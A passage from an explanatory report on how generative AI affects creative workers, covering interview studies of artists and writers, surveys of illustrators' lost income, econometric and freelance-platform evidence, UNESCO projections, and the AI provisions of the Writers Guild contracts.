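The sample is small, and its members were probably more critical of AI than most people. Taylor and colleagues cite an American survey in which women and non-binary, transgender and disabled people viewed AI more negatively than members of dominant social groups did. The survey of 378 visual artists may be skewed in the same way, since about a fifth of them identified as transgender and a quarter as disabled. The interviews are most useful as evidence about motives. People with little income to lose from AI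 still refused it, so fear for their own livelihoods can't fully explain why workers refuse AI.

### The work of proving that a person made it

Artists who never use AI may still have to convince other people that they don't. One digital artist told Jiang and colleagues about recording the process of making most pieces, after seeing other artists falsely accused of using AI. Another described "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now".

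The fan artists in Taylor and colleagues' study understood why people accuse artists of using AI, because some of them checked images for signs of it themselves. They looked for mistakes in hands, such as extra fingers, and saw people on social media repost suspicious pictures with a list of the signs. One participant doubted that anyone could reliably identify AI images. Another participant's friends had begun to film themselves drawing and adopt more distinctive styles to avoid being accused. Successful accusations may protect a community from undisclosed AI pictures, but they also give honest artists more reason to document their work.

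Writers can't film brushstrokes to show the human behind their work, but *AI Rivalry as a Craft*, an earlier interview study by Varanasi and colleagues, describes what some did instead. One freelance writer of search-engine articles bid for jobs online with personal, humorous cover letters and a new profile picture of themselves teaching their daughter to write. A journalist kept a log for his editor that separated articles he had written himself from those in which he had used AI. He logged investigations and features but not press releases or routine event coverage, presumably because he cared less about who got the credit for those.

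In the tool frame, users get the credit or blame for what they do with AI, but here non-users are doing extra, unpaid work because of how others use it.

### How writers resist AI, and how they embrace it

Varanasi and colleagues interviewed 25 American writers between March and June 2024. They included a poet, a screenwriter and paralegals, and averaged about 18 years' experience. The researchers sorted what the writers did by whether it resisted or embraced AI, and whether it expanded or reduced their job.

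| | Expanding the job | Cutting it back |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting AI | A journalist adds interviews with local people that AI-written news sites lack | A screenwriter does less research and fewer drafts to keep up |
| Embracing AI | A social media writer reacts to ChatGPT's plot outlines when stuck on a script | A writer hands over hours of background research |

The screenwriter refused to use AI, but it still affected her work. She once earned $10,000 for a script. By the time of the interview, clients wanted scripts faster and offered far less money, and she expected them to hire someone who used AI if she turned them down. So she accepted their terms and lowered the quality of her writing. Varanasi and colleagues point out that this could make it harder for employers to tell human writing from AI writing, which would increase the pressure on everyone to use AI.

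A brand writer faced pressure from her employer to use AI and from other writers to avoid it. Her marketing agency, which worked for beauty and fashion companies, abruptly began requiring its writers to generate text with AI and then edit it. She found this demeaning and sometimes added a few paragraphs of her own, although this took longer and her managers couldn't tell she had done it. She also checked prospective clients carefully, with help from a group of writers who kept a list of "safe" companies. She said that being seen as in favour of AI was "a sure-shot way to end your career before it starts".

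These categories describe what people did on one occasion better than types of people. A ghostwriter of children's stories resisted AI in his creative work, but asked ChatGPT for help after spending hours trying to name a shy duckling's school. He used none of its suggestions, but they led him to a name of his own. This fits the later survey by Varanasi and colleagues, in which rivalry with AI was associated with both expanding a job and cutting it back.

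Embracing AI also created work. A paralegal who used ChatGPT to draft a business plan for an immigration application had to set aside two or three hours at a time, because if she stopped halfway and returned a few days later, she could no longer follow why she had asked each question, and the model might not continue along the same lines. Four of the writers also gave AI tasks that were important to their jobs but difficult for them. One, trained as a technical writer, used ChatGPT to produce the "bubbly" voice a marketing client wanted. He could recognise that voice but struggled to write in it, and delegating it gave him little chance to learn.

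The owner of a small publishing house went further and replaced the entire writing staff with ChatGPT. The owner was relieved not to have to give writers "therapy sessions" when they fell behind. The study classes this as delegation because the owner handed over work and still oversaw the result. The writers lost their jobs, and the interview gives only the owner's side.

Varanasi and colleagues looked for people who had access to AI and enough autonomy to reshape their own work. These participants should therefore have more choice about using AI than writers in general. Even so, six of the 25 had employers who had introduced AI into their work, officially or unofficially.

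### Handing over a bounded task

Workers who delegate to AI usually give a model a limited task and keep responsibility for the result. To study this in advertising and branding, Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people from 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada in spring and summer 2024. Joffe works for Google, which sells generative AI.

The agency workers often began by giving the model a role. An art director told ChatGPT to write as a 35-year-old professional in the pharmaceutical field and supplied examples of the style he wanted. They then set limits on the task. To find out what customers were complaining about, a consumer researcher had the model go through their comments line by line and sort them into five categories. She treated it like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst" and checked its work closely to avoid wrong information.

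Workers then reworked the AI's output. One creative director had ChatGPT pretend to be a marketing executive at the client's company, then a customer, since the two wanted different things. If the copy's youthful tone seemed forced, he said so and asked for another version. He took words and phrases from the many drafts and rewrote the rest himself. Sometimes workers had to take a task back from the AI. Another art director found that Photoshop's AI saved her weeks of retouching but turned cotton flowers "into sludge".

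Clients helped decide where delegation to AI stopped. Some accepted it for early concepts but refused it in finished work. A copywriter said an agency had to disclose AI use once work went ahead, but not in a pitch, when it was only proposing ideas. An executive creative director had used AI pictures in many pitches, but none had reached the public. One art director's agency had its own reason not to deliver AI pictures, since they would weaken its argument that clients were paying for something only people could add.

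Clarke and Joffe argue that the debate over whether AI will replace creative workers or augment them is too simple, because people have to do so much to make its output usable. This describes the staff they interviewed well but is less convincing for some people outside the agencies. One agency had copied the voices that make announcements in its clients' shops, which cut the time to produce an advertisement from two or three weeks to two or three days. Half of this work now used AI voices, which the creative director said was quicker because "there's no human required". Another agency gave a client sample images and prompts so that the client could make new product pictures every month without a photo shoot.

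Those two agencies had delegated a task that used to be someone else's job, and whether a worker is delegating or replacing someone can depend on whose task it was. Clarke and Joffe didn't interview any voice performers or photographers, and acknowledge that their study gives only the agencies' perspective.

### Chinese painters who changed their minds

For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, a team led by Yibo Meng interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, and also asked them to rate statements from 0 to 10. At the start, 11 were professionals at game studios, publishers and design firms, and six were hobbyists.

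| Average rating | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about using AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

Painters' attitudes toward AI became more negative as AI pictures spread through social media in 2022, then improved sharply for two years before levelling off. Their concern about copyright also rose, and stayed high even when they were most positive about AI. Many now used AI themselves, but painters still objected to how companies use artists' work.

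Even when the average was high, not everyone was happy to use AI. In 2022, a painter felt out of touch because colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat. In 2024, when the average was at its peak, he said, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice". AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days, but he still thought his own work looked better.

*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the interviews and follows individuals more closely. One professional illustrator went from refusing AI to delegating to it. In 2022, she said that AI that borrowed from her drawings without permission was stealing her future opportunities. By 2024, she was using it for backgrounds and found it extremely convenient. By 2025, she could produce three or four concept drawings a day instead of one a week, for about the same money. Clients took much of the benefit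 and asked for more revisions because she was fast.

Others limited what they used AI for. Another professional used it for backgrounds, colour references and some rough layouts, but never for a character's face, because designing the face made her feel that she was drawing rather than approving someone else's work. A hobbyist always sketched by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, then corrected its mistakes and finished the details. Meng and colleagues call this agency partitioning, meaning that a person decides which tasks, responsibilities and claims of authorship stay human, and may later revise that decision.

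In 2022 a design student dismissed AI images as "visual gibberish". Three years later he was no longer angry, but he didn't know where he fitted in now that AI could do in seconds what he had spent years learning. A painter muted three or four group chats after tiring of people showing off their AI pictures in the morning and others ranting about them in the afternoon.

The professionals became more accepting than the hobbyists. Among painters with complete records whose status didn't change, the five professionals averaged close to 8 for overall attitude in 2025 and the three hobbyists about 6. The researchers suggest that deadlines and clients pushed professionals towards AI, while hobbyists were free to stay selective. This seems to conflict with the survey of 378 visual artists, most of them professionals who never used AI. The kind of work may explain the difference. China's games and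 web comics industries reward speed, and many of these painters had employers or colleagues who used AI, whereas many of the artists in the other survey were freelancers whose clients didn't want it. The two studies also recruited differently, so the comparison is tentative.

The averages are easily skewed with so few participants, and the two papers disagree on how many there were in 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2024 and 2025, the first paper reports 13 and the second reports 14. The published averages fit the higher number, because 13 whole-number ratings can't average 7.57. The first paper also lists one painter as leaving the study after 2022, though both papers quote comments he made in 2025. The dated individual accounts are probably more informative than the trend line.

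Jia, Zhao and Zhang (2025) interviewed 18 creative workers for *Will potential threats persist?* and found that their attitudes developed as they first encountered AI, adopted it and adapted to it. Some of these changes came with stress and others with a greater sense of autonomy. Support from the organisation and the influence of other people also affected attitudes, so two workers who started with the same opinion could end up using AI quite differently.

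### How free the choice is

Calling AI a tool implies that the person using it chose to do so. The ghostwriter with the duckling and the hobbyist who lets AI fill in colours did choose, but the brand writer's agency made the decision for her. She is therefore the wrong person to blame for using AI or to accuse of betraying other writers.

No study here measures how many creative workers use AI against their will. At least 19 percent of the visual artists surveyed resisted encouragement to use AI, but the respondents may have been unusually determined, and people who couldn't afford to refuse may have been less inclined to answer. The interviews suggest that refusal is easiest for people who don't depend on the income or whose clients want human work, and hardest for employees whose managers have built AI into the job.

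Pressure can also stop people from using AI. About a third of the visual artists had clients or superiors who discouraged it. An illustrator who risks being blacklisted isn't entirely free to experiment with it.

Many of the choices workers have are about how much to use AI, what to use it for, and whom to tell. Some workers can choose whether to use the software but have no say in the conditions it creates. A contract that barred employers from requiring AI would help the brand writer but not the screenwriter, whose clients asked only for faster and cheaper scripts.

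## Effects on income and jobs

The screenwriter who once earned $10,000 for a script found that clients now offered far less. It is harder to tell whether creative workers as a group are losing income, and two findings published in 2026 seem to conflict. In a survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, 46 percent of respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. A study by the economist Christos Makridis in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* found little evidence that American artists had earned less in the occupations where AI could do the most.

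Both findings may be right. An illustrator can lose one commission and find another, and average earnings can hold steady while some people lose most of their income. The two studies also counted different people. Makridis's data come from the United States and end in 2024, before AI systems could complete many paid projects on their own.

### What the illustrators reported

In *AI and the Future of Illustration*, its invitation to the survey, the Association of Illustrators asked people to pass the questionnaire on to illustrators, agents, educators and graduates, and explained that the answers would support campaigning and talks with the government. It also wanted to hear from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but someone who has lost a commission has more reason to spend ten minutes on the questions. The 549 illustrators who took part are not a random sample, and 46 percent is probably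 too high for British illustrators as a whole.

The figure for 2025 was 32 percent, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 based on reporting in the British trade magazine The Bookseller. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, calls the change an increase of 14 percent, but the figure rose by 14 percentage points, or about 44 percent.

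Some of that increase may come from differences between the groups surveyed. The association's report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and if the 32 percent comes from that survey, the two samples were very different in size and perhaps in other ways. Illustrators also seem to have been asked whether they had *ever* lost work to AI. Someone who lost one job in 2023 would answer yes every year afterwards, so the percentage could keep rising even if clients were switching to AI more slowly than before.

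The overall share of respondents who had lost work to AI also depends on the make-up of the sample. Among those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60 percent had lost work, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure of 46 percent therefore implies that about 42 percent of respondents considered themselves part of such a group. If only 20 percent had, the overall figure would have been about 41 percent.

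The survey is more informative about the size of the losses. Of the respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate their losses over the past year, more than half put them at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more. Even if each person lost only the lowest amount in their bracket, and everyone below £2,500 lost nothing, the average would be roughly £3,500. These estimates leave out jobs that clients gave to AI without contacting an illustrator.

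AI also changed the jobs that illustrators kept. Thirty-one percent of respondents faced pressure to accept lower fees, and 27 percent had to deliver sooner. Clients sent 62 percent of respondents AI-generated images as part of a brief, and asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw such an image. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) reports the association's conclusion that AI is changing how clients structure and value commissions, as well as how many they offer.

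More than half of the illustrators said their income from illustration had fallen over the past year. The association cautions against blaming AI for all of the decline, because the economy was weak and clients had long been cutting creative budgets.

### Losing work without losing income

A survey of British photographers shows why lost work and lower income should be measured separately. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the Association of Photographers' estimated 3,000 members responded. Of these, 58 percent had lost work to AI, yet respondents reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year. Commissions were falling, so some had presumably raised their fees or found other work. Photographers whose businesses failed may also have left the association, which would exclude them from the average.

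Something similar may be happening to prices in Germany. *Berufssituation Illustrator:innen 2025* (2025), a survey by the German professional association Illustratoren Organisation, covered 856 illustrators, three-quarters of whom were self-employed as their main occupation. More than half had raised their hourly rate or planned to. But 58 percent wanted more illustration work than they had, and they most often named a shortage of commissions as the obstacle. Looking only at hourly rates would therefore overstate how well these illustrators were doing.

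The share of German respondents who noticed effects from AI image generators rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025. These figures, like those from the British survey, do not show how much money anyone lost. Among full-time self-employed respondents, 23 percent had a net turnover below €12,000 in 2024, so losing a few thousand euros would be serious for many of them.

*Brave New World?*, a report that The Independent described in January 2026, appears to offer some support for the British figure for 2025. It states that nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI. However, it gives the same 58 percent for photographers as PetaPixel, so it may be repeating the professional associations' own surveys rather than adding new evidence.

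### How Makridis compares occupations

Makridis started from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could perform or assist with. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues developed the measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They divided occupations into tasks and considered whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is roughly the share of its tasks that pass this test. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these scores:

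| Occupation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, so a high score does not predict job losses. If composers could write out orchestral parts in half the time, their score would be 0.70 whether they took on more commissions or film companies hired fewer of them.

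Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used the scores to compare changes in highly exposed artistic occupations with changes in less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing composers' pay in 2021 and 2023 would not isolate the effect of AI, because inflation and the end of the pandemic also affected their pay.

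Suppose, with invented numbers, that composers' average earnings rose by 5 percent after ChatGPT's release and dancers' rose by 7 percent. If both would have risen equally without the difference in exposure to generative AI, then composers' greater exposure reduced their earnings growth by an estimated 2 percentage points.

With many occupations and years, the comparison becomes an equation. A simplified version is:

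Yₒₜ = aₒ + gₜ + bₜEₒ + eₒₜ

- Yₒₜ is the outcome, such as the logarithm of earnings, for occupation o in year t.
- aₒ allows for lasting differences between occupations, such as composers always earning more than dancers.
- gₜ allows for anything that affects every artistic occupation equally in a given year.
- Eₒ is the occupation's exposure score.
- bₜ shows how far earnings in more exposed occupations moved away from those in less exposed ones by year t, compared with a year before ChatGPT.
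- eₒₜ is whatever the equation fails to explain.

If b for 2023 were −0.10 (again an invented number), composers' earnings would have fallen by about 6.6 percent relative to dancers', because the two groups' scores differ by 0.66.

Makridis's estimates of the effect on earnings were close to zero, and slightly positive in some versions of the analysis. Results for employment were mixed. In some versions, employment grew more slowly in 2023 in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, a summary of the research, he writes that employers can cut hiring and contracting before they change wages, so early damage would probably appear in employment first.

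Working hours changed more clearly than earnings. Artists in exposed occupations worked more hours from 2022, while their earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then lost some of that gain. If hours rose by more than earnings, these artists were earning less per hour. Makridis suggests they may have been making more versions of each piece, or that new ways of working had not yet brought financial benefits. ChatGPT can't explain the longer hours during most of 2022, because OpenAI only released it on 30 November that year.

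### What the comparison can miss

An estimate near zero is not necessarily strong evidence of no effect. *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) quotes Makridis as saying that earnings growth was slightly higher but "the standard errors were high", meaning the estimates were imprecise. For example, a hypothetical estimate of +1 percent with a margin of error of 6 points would be compatible with anything from a 5 percent loss to a 7 percent gain.

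The method also can't detect a loss that affects all the occupations equally. If AI reduced composers' and actors' earnings by the same percentage, the difference between them wouldn't change, and the equation would attribute the fall to the year. This could matter for actors in particular, because their score of 0.18 measures exposure to language models but not to voice-cloning software. Other kinds of AI may therefore have affected the less exposed occupations.

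The comparison fits illustrators poorly for a similar reason. The exposure scores reflect language models, whereas the illustrators in the British survey were losing work to image generators. The American occupational classification also groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, who mostly sell to different buyers, so a large fall in fees for magazine illustrations would only slightly change that category's average.

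Other events may have distorted the comparison between artists with high and low exposure to AI. Many of the least exposed artists are performers, whose employment would have grown unusually fast even without ChatGPT as they returned to work after the theatre closures of 2020. This may partly explain why highly exposed occupations grew more slowly by comparison in 2023. The Hollywood strikes that year probably had the opposite effect, since they put many actors out of work for months. The two effects may not have cancelled out.

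None of this disproves Makridis's result, which is still good evidence against a sudden collapse in American artists' earnings by 2024, as some people had predicted. But Makridis warns against taking it as reassurance that AI poses no risk to artists' jobs.

### How average wages can hide freelancers' losses

Makridis used two main sources on pay. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, come from employers and cover only people on a payroll, so they exclude freelancers. The American Community Survey, from the Census Bureau, goes to households and includes the self-employed, so Makridis considers it the better source on artists.

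The household survey still misses some creative work. It records each person's primary occupation, the work they do for pay most of the time (National Endowment for the Arts, 2025). A teacher who illustrates children's books at weekends counts as a teacher, so if the commissions stopped, the survey's figure for artists' average earnings would not change.

A hypothetical country has 100 staff illustrators and 100 freelancers. After image generators arrive, staff receive a small pay rise, while each freelancer loses a quarter of their commissions and keeps charging the same fee.

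| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff wage | £36,000 | £36,720 | +2% |
| Commissions per freelancer | 60 | 45 | −25% |
| Fee per commission | £500 | £500 | 0% |
| Average freelance income | £30,000 | £22,500 | −25% |
| Average for all 200 illustrators | £33,000 | £29,610 | −10% |

A payroll survey would show that illustrators' wages had gone up by 2 percent, while a household survey that included everyone would show the 10 percent fall.

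Now suppose that the same total loss falls on only 25 of the freelancers. They lose all their commissions and take jobs in shops, while the other 75 still earn £30,000. The household survey now counts the 25 as shop workers. The remaining 175 illustrators earn £33,840 on average, 2.5 percent more than before, although an eighth of all illustrators have lost their profession. The damage appears only in the number of illustrators, which has fallen from 200 to 175.

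Employment figures are therefore at least as important as earnings, and Makridis's results on employment are his least reassuring ones. The example shows how the British survey and the American data could both be accurate, but it doesn't show that this is what happened. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same freelancers over time, including those who leave.

Job postings don't show lost work either. Adobe compared two sets of American job postings six months apart and found more openings for creative professionals in the second. But a company that advertises for a designer with AI skills may have stopped hiring three freelancers, and the postings would show only the new job. Six months is also too short to separate a lasting trend from ordinary seasonal hiring.

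### What happened on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms are websites where clients post short jobs and freelancers compete for them. Their records cover work that payroll data leave out, and Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* uses evidence from this market. The records also include dates, so researchers can see what changed within months of a new model's release.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms. They used the same kind of comparison as Makridis, between freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT was likely to affect, such as copy-editing and proofreading, and freelancers in less affected occupations. For image work, they looked at what happened after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022.

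In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) analysed more than a million job posts by clients on a global platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared writing and coding jobs with work that depended more on manual skills, such as office administration and video and audio services.

| Study | What it measured | Effect on text work | Effect on image work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer each month | −2% | −3.7% |
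| Hui and colleagues | Earnings per freelancer each month | −5.2% | −9.4% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Number of job posts | −21% (includes coding) | −17% |

In the Upwork study, freelancers' earnings fell by a larger percentage than their number of jobs. For image work, this implies roughly 6 percent less income per job, either because clients paid less or because the remaining jobs were smaller. A good record did not protect freelancers, and Hui and colleagues found some signs that the most successful ones lost more than the rest, which casts doubt on the common advice that skilled workers need not worry.

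The two studies' results differ so much partly because they measured different things. A client can post a job and then hire nobody, so a fall in posts need not produce an equal fall in paid work. Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers, and if some left the platform, those who remained would have had fewer competitors. Neither study shows whether clients who stopped posting used AI, hired staff or found freelancers elsewhere.

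Both are early evidence about platform work, where jobs tend to be short and clearly specified, and clients often hire strangers on price. A publisher who has worked with the same illustrator for ten years may behave quite differently. The comparison groups are also dated. Demirci and colleagues could reasonably treat video and audio work as relatively safe in 2023, but later models are much better at both.

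In a third platform study, *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues divided job posts into 116 groups by the skills they required. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below the level expected from earlier trends. The fall was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled, which helps the average freelancer in the data but not translators who can't program.

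Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese platform where many people post illustrations without a client. Artists there often draw characters from existing series such as Pokémon, and AI pictures became far more common for some series than for others. Illustrators who drew the series with the most AI pictures reduced their uploads more than other illustrators did. They also drew characters from a wider range of series and avoided the tags most common on AI pictures.

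A fall in uploads doesn't necessarily mean a fall in income, because artists might post less for other reasons. The British photographers' association found 46 percent fewer pictures visible on members' websites, and suspected that members were trying to keep their work out of training data. But that motive alone would not explain why the Pixiv illustrators who faced the most AI competition cut back the most. Competition seems to have discouraged them, at least from posting in public.

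### "Good enough" work and the first jobs in a career

AI can take an illustrator's job without matching the illustrator's quality. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, discusses this problem of "good enough" output and the future of entry-level work in a 2026 report on Canada. The two are closely related because beginners often get the small jobs for which clients demand the least.

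Suppose a café owner thinks an illustrator's poster would be worth £400 to the business and an AI-generated one only £200. Hiring the illustrator for £250 would leave the owner £150 ahead, but the AI poster costs almost nothing and would leave the owner nearly £200 ahead. The owner therefore chooses AI, despite valuing the illustrator's poster twice as highly.

A publisher commissioning the cover of a major novel might make the opposite decision. If a good cover costs £1,500 and brings in £5,000 in extra sales, the publisher gains £3,500. A free but mediocre cover that brings in £1,500 would leave the publisher £2,000 worse off than the good one. An established illustrator who mainly works on such covers might notice little change for years.

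New illustrators rely more than established ones on small jobs such as café posters, both for money and for practice. If those jobs disappear, the profession's total income could fall only slightly at first, because each job paid little. Earnings data for current illustrators would therefore show almost none of the damage to beginners.

Evidence that beginners are already losing work is limited. Teutloff and colleagues found lower demand for novices even in skills that AI complemented, but Hui and colleagues' finding about successful freelancers suggests that beginners were not the only ones to lose work. Perhaps AI made average work good enough for clients who used to pay extra for the best.

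### UNESCO's projections for 2028

In early 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, which warns that generative AI could cost music creators 24 percent of their revenue by 2028 and audiovisual creators 21 percent. These figures are projections rather than measured losses, and other assumptions would produce different numbers.

The percentages match those in a study that the consultancy PMP Strategy prepared for CISAC in December 2024. CISAC is an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for composers, screenwriters, directors and other creators, so it has an interest in stronger copyright protection. That interest is a reason to examine how the consultancy reached its figures, though it does not make the study wrong.

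PMP Strategy assumed that the law would not change, which in many countries meant that AI companies would keep training models without paying creators. It projected that human creators would lose royalties as AI-generated material took a share of the market. By 2028, this material would bring in about 20 percent of the revenue of music streaming services and about 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which sell background music for advertisements, shops and videos.

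The estimate for music libraries is more plausible than the one for streaming. Someone who needs thirty seconds of cheerful music for a training video rarely cares who wrote it, but many people choose songs because they like the singer. If AI music took 10 percent of streaming revenue instead of 20, the projected loss from streaming would fall by about half.

The averages also hide large differences between occupations. PMP Strategy estimated that 56 percent of revenue was at risk for people who translate films and programmes for subtitles and dubbing, compared with 15 to 20 percent for screenwriters and directors. The estimate for translators is consistent with what workers reported in the British survey of creative industries, where translators were already among the worst affected.

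A projected loss of 24 percent is relative to what creators would have earned in 2028 without losses to AI, so their income may not fall 24 percent from today's level. If music revenue would otherwise have grown by 20 percent (an invented figure), losing 24 percent of the higher amount would leave creators about 9 percent below today's income. The projection can be checked against 2028 royalties once the societies have collected them, but even then nobody will know exactly what creators would have earned without AI.

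### Why data that end in 2024 may be out of date

AI systems have improved so much since Makridis's data end that clients in late 2026 have very different options. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures some of that improvement. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay and gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Human evaluators then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's.

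In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in the index, so a client who wanted a whole project done to a professional standard in 2024 almost always needed a person. By November 2026, the best available agent, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent in Anthropic's comparison.

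Much of the index is creative work, including video, animation, graphic design and audio, but it also contains architecture, engineering drawings and data analysis. The overall score is therefore not a success rate for creative projects, and it doesn't mean that AI could do 41 percent of an illustrator's jobs. In the first round, though, creative projects were well represented among the agents' few successes, with examples including sound effects for a video game and designs for logos and advertisements.

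The projects are also easier to hand to an agent than much freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that required the freelancer to talk with the client, but a picture book illustrator may spend weeks discussing drafts with an editor. Clients may also prefer human work for legal reasons or because their customers object to AI, as some of the visual artists' clients did. The index measures what a client could hand to an agent and doesn't count how many clients have done so.

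Demand for freelancers can fall before AI can complete whole projects. Clients were already posting fewer writing and image jobs in 2023, when no agent could have come close to 41 percent. Someone who needed a product description or a simple picture could type a request into a chatbot and fix the result themselves. Agents that can finish larger projects put other commissions at risk, including longer and better-paid ones, and earnings figures for 2024 can't show whether clients have started giving those to agents.

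## Bargaining over consent, pay and control

Unions and artists' groups have had to negotiate over AI without knowing how much work it will take from their members. Many of their demands concern the terms on which companies use it. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) report that creative workers' accounts of harm often involve developers training models on their output without consent, credit or compensation. Employees often also demand a say in whether their employer can make them use AI.

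How workers can press these demands depends heavily on their legal status. American studios hire screenwriters and actors as employees, who can bargain together and strike, but the studio normally owns the copyright in their work. Novelists and illustrators more often work for themselves and keep their copyrights, so they can sue an AI developer but have no employer to bargain with.

### What screenwriters won in 2023

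The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike in 2023 with three main demands about AI. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the union wanted to stop AI from writing or rewriting scripts, studios from using AI output as source material, and anyone from training AI on members' work. The writers got most of what they wanted on the first two and left the third unresolved.

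Bargaining produced Article 72 of the Hollywood writers' 2023 contract, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints in full. Paragraph A defines generative AI in much the usual way and excludes older kinds of AI, such as those used for visual effects.

Under paragraph B, an AI can't be a "writer" because it isn't a person, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and other writing that earn a writer pay and credit. The guild's summary, "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", is therefore true by definition. A studio can still generate a script with AI, and paragraph C covers what happens then.

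Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to fix it. Without paragraph C, the studio could pay the lower fee for a rewrite. It could also treat the AI draft as source material, like a novel, and give the writer a lesser credit. Paragraph C prevents both. The studio has to tell the writer that AI produced the draft, and pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay plus the usual supplement for starting without assigned material. The writer also stays eligible for "separated rights", which are benefits, such as payments for sequels, that normally go to the first writer of an original story. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the result, that writer gets a rewrite fee, because the draft is a person's work.

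The British translator whose client stopped commissioning translations and instead sent AI text to review had no such protection. A client who pays by the type of job can offer a reviewer less than a translator. Under paragraph C, the writer's minimum fee stays the same even if the studio generates the first draft with AI.

The paragraph covers only AI writing that nobody has "previously published or exploited", so a studio might publish an AI story online and then adapt it. The companies promised not to evade the rule by publishing AI material. The duty to disclose is also narrower in the contract than in the guild's summary. According to the summary, studios must disclose whether "any materials given to the writer" came from AI, but paragraph C applies only to written material that the studio tells the writer to use as the basis for a script. AI-generated pictures sent to suggest a film's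 mood would arguably fall outside paragraph C.

Paragraphs D and E give each side a veto over the writer's use of AI. A writer who wants to use ChatGPT needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse if, for example, AI might weaken its copyright. The company can't make a writer use a program that generates script material, but it can require other software, such as a plagiarism checker. In LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, one writer describes the option to use AI as "us being open to the future" and adds that every writer he knows loathes it.

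This veto is limited, because paragraph C still lets a studio generate text itself and tell a writer to rework it. Under the same terms, the brand writer whose agency made her generate copy with AI and then edit it could have refused to generate the copy but not to edit it, though she would have received a writer's fee for the editing.

Both sides reserved their rights on training in paragraph F, so the guild can still argue that companies may not train AI on members' scripts, and the companies can still disagree. Paragraph G requires each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss the company's current and planned uses of AI. The companies can insist on confidentiality, so ordinary members may never hear what the companies disclosed.

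Most of this extends ideas that were in the contract long before AI. John Rogers, co-chair of the guild's AI committee, told the guild magazine Written By that the agreement had always dealt with authorship, credit and payment for reuse. The guild mainly stopped studios from using AI to get around those older rules.

### What changed for writers in 2026

WGA members approved a new four-year contract on 24 April 2026, by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It keeps all of Article 72 and adds one obligation about training. According to the WGA's summary, companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including any remuneration for writers".

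The wording in the memorandum that the WGA (2026) signed with the studios is narrower than the summary suggests. A company has to give notice only if all of these are true:

- The company receives compensation for the licence.
- The licence goes to an outside business, not an affiliated one.
- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

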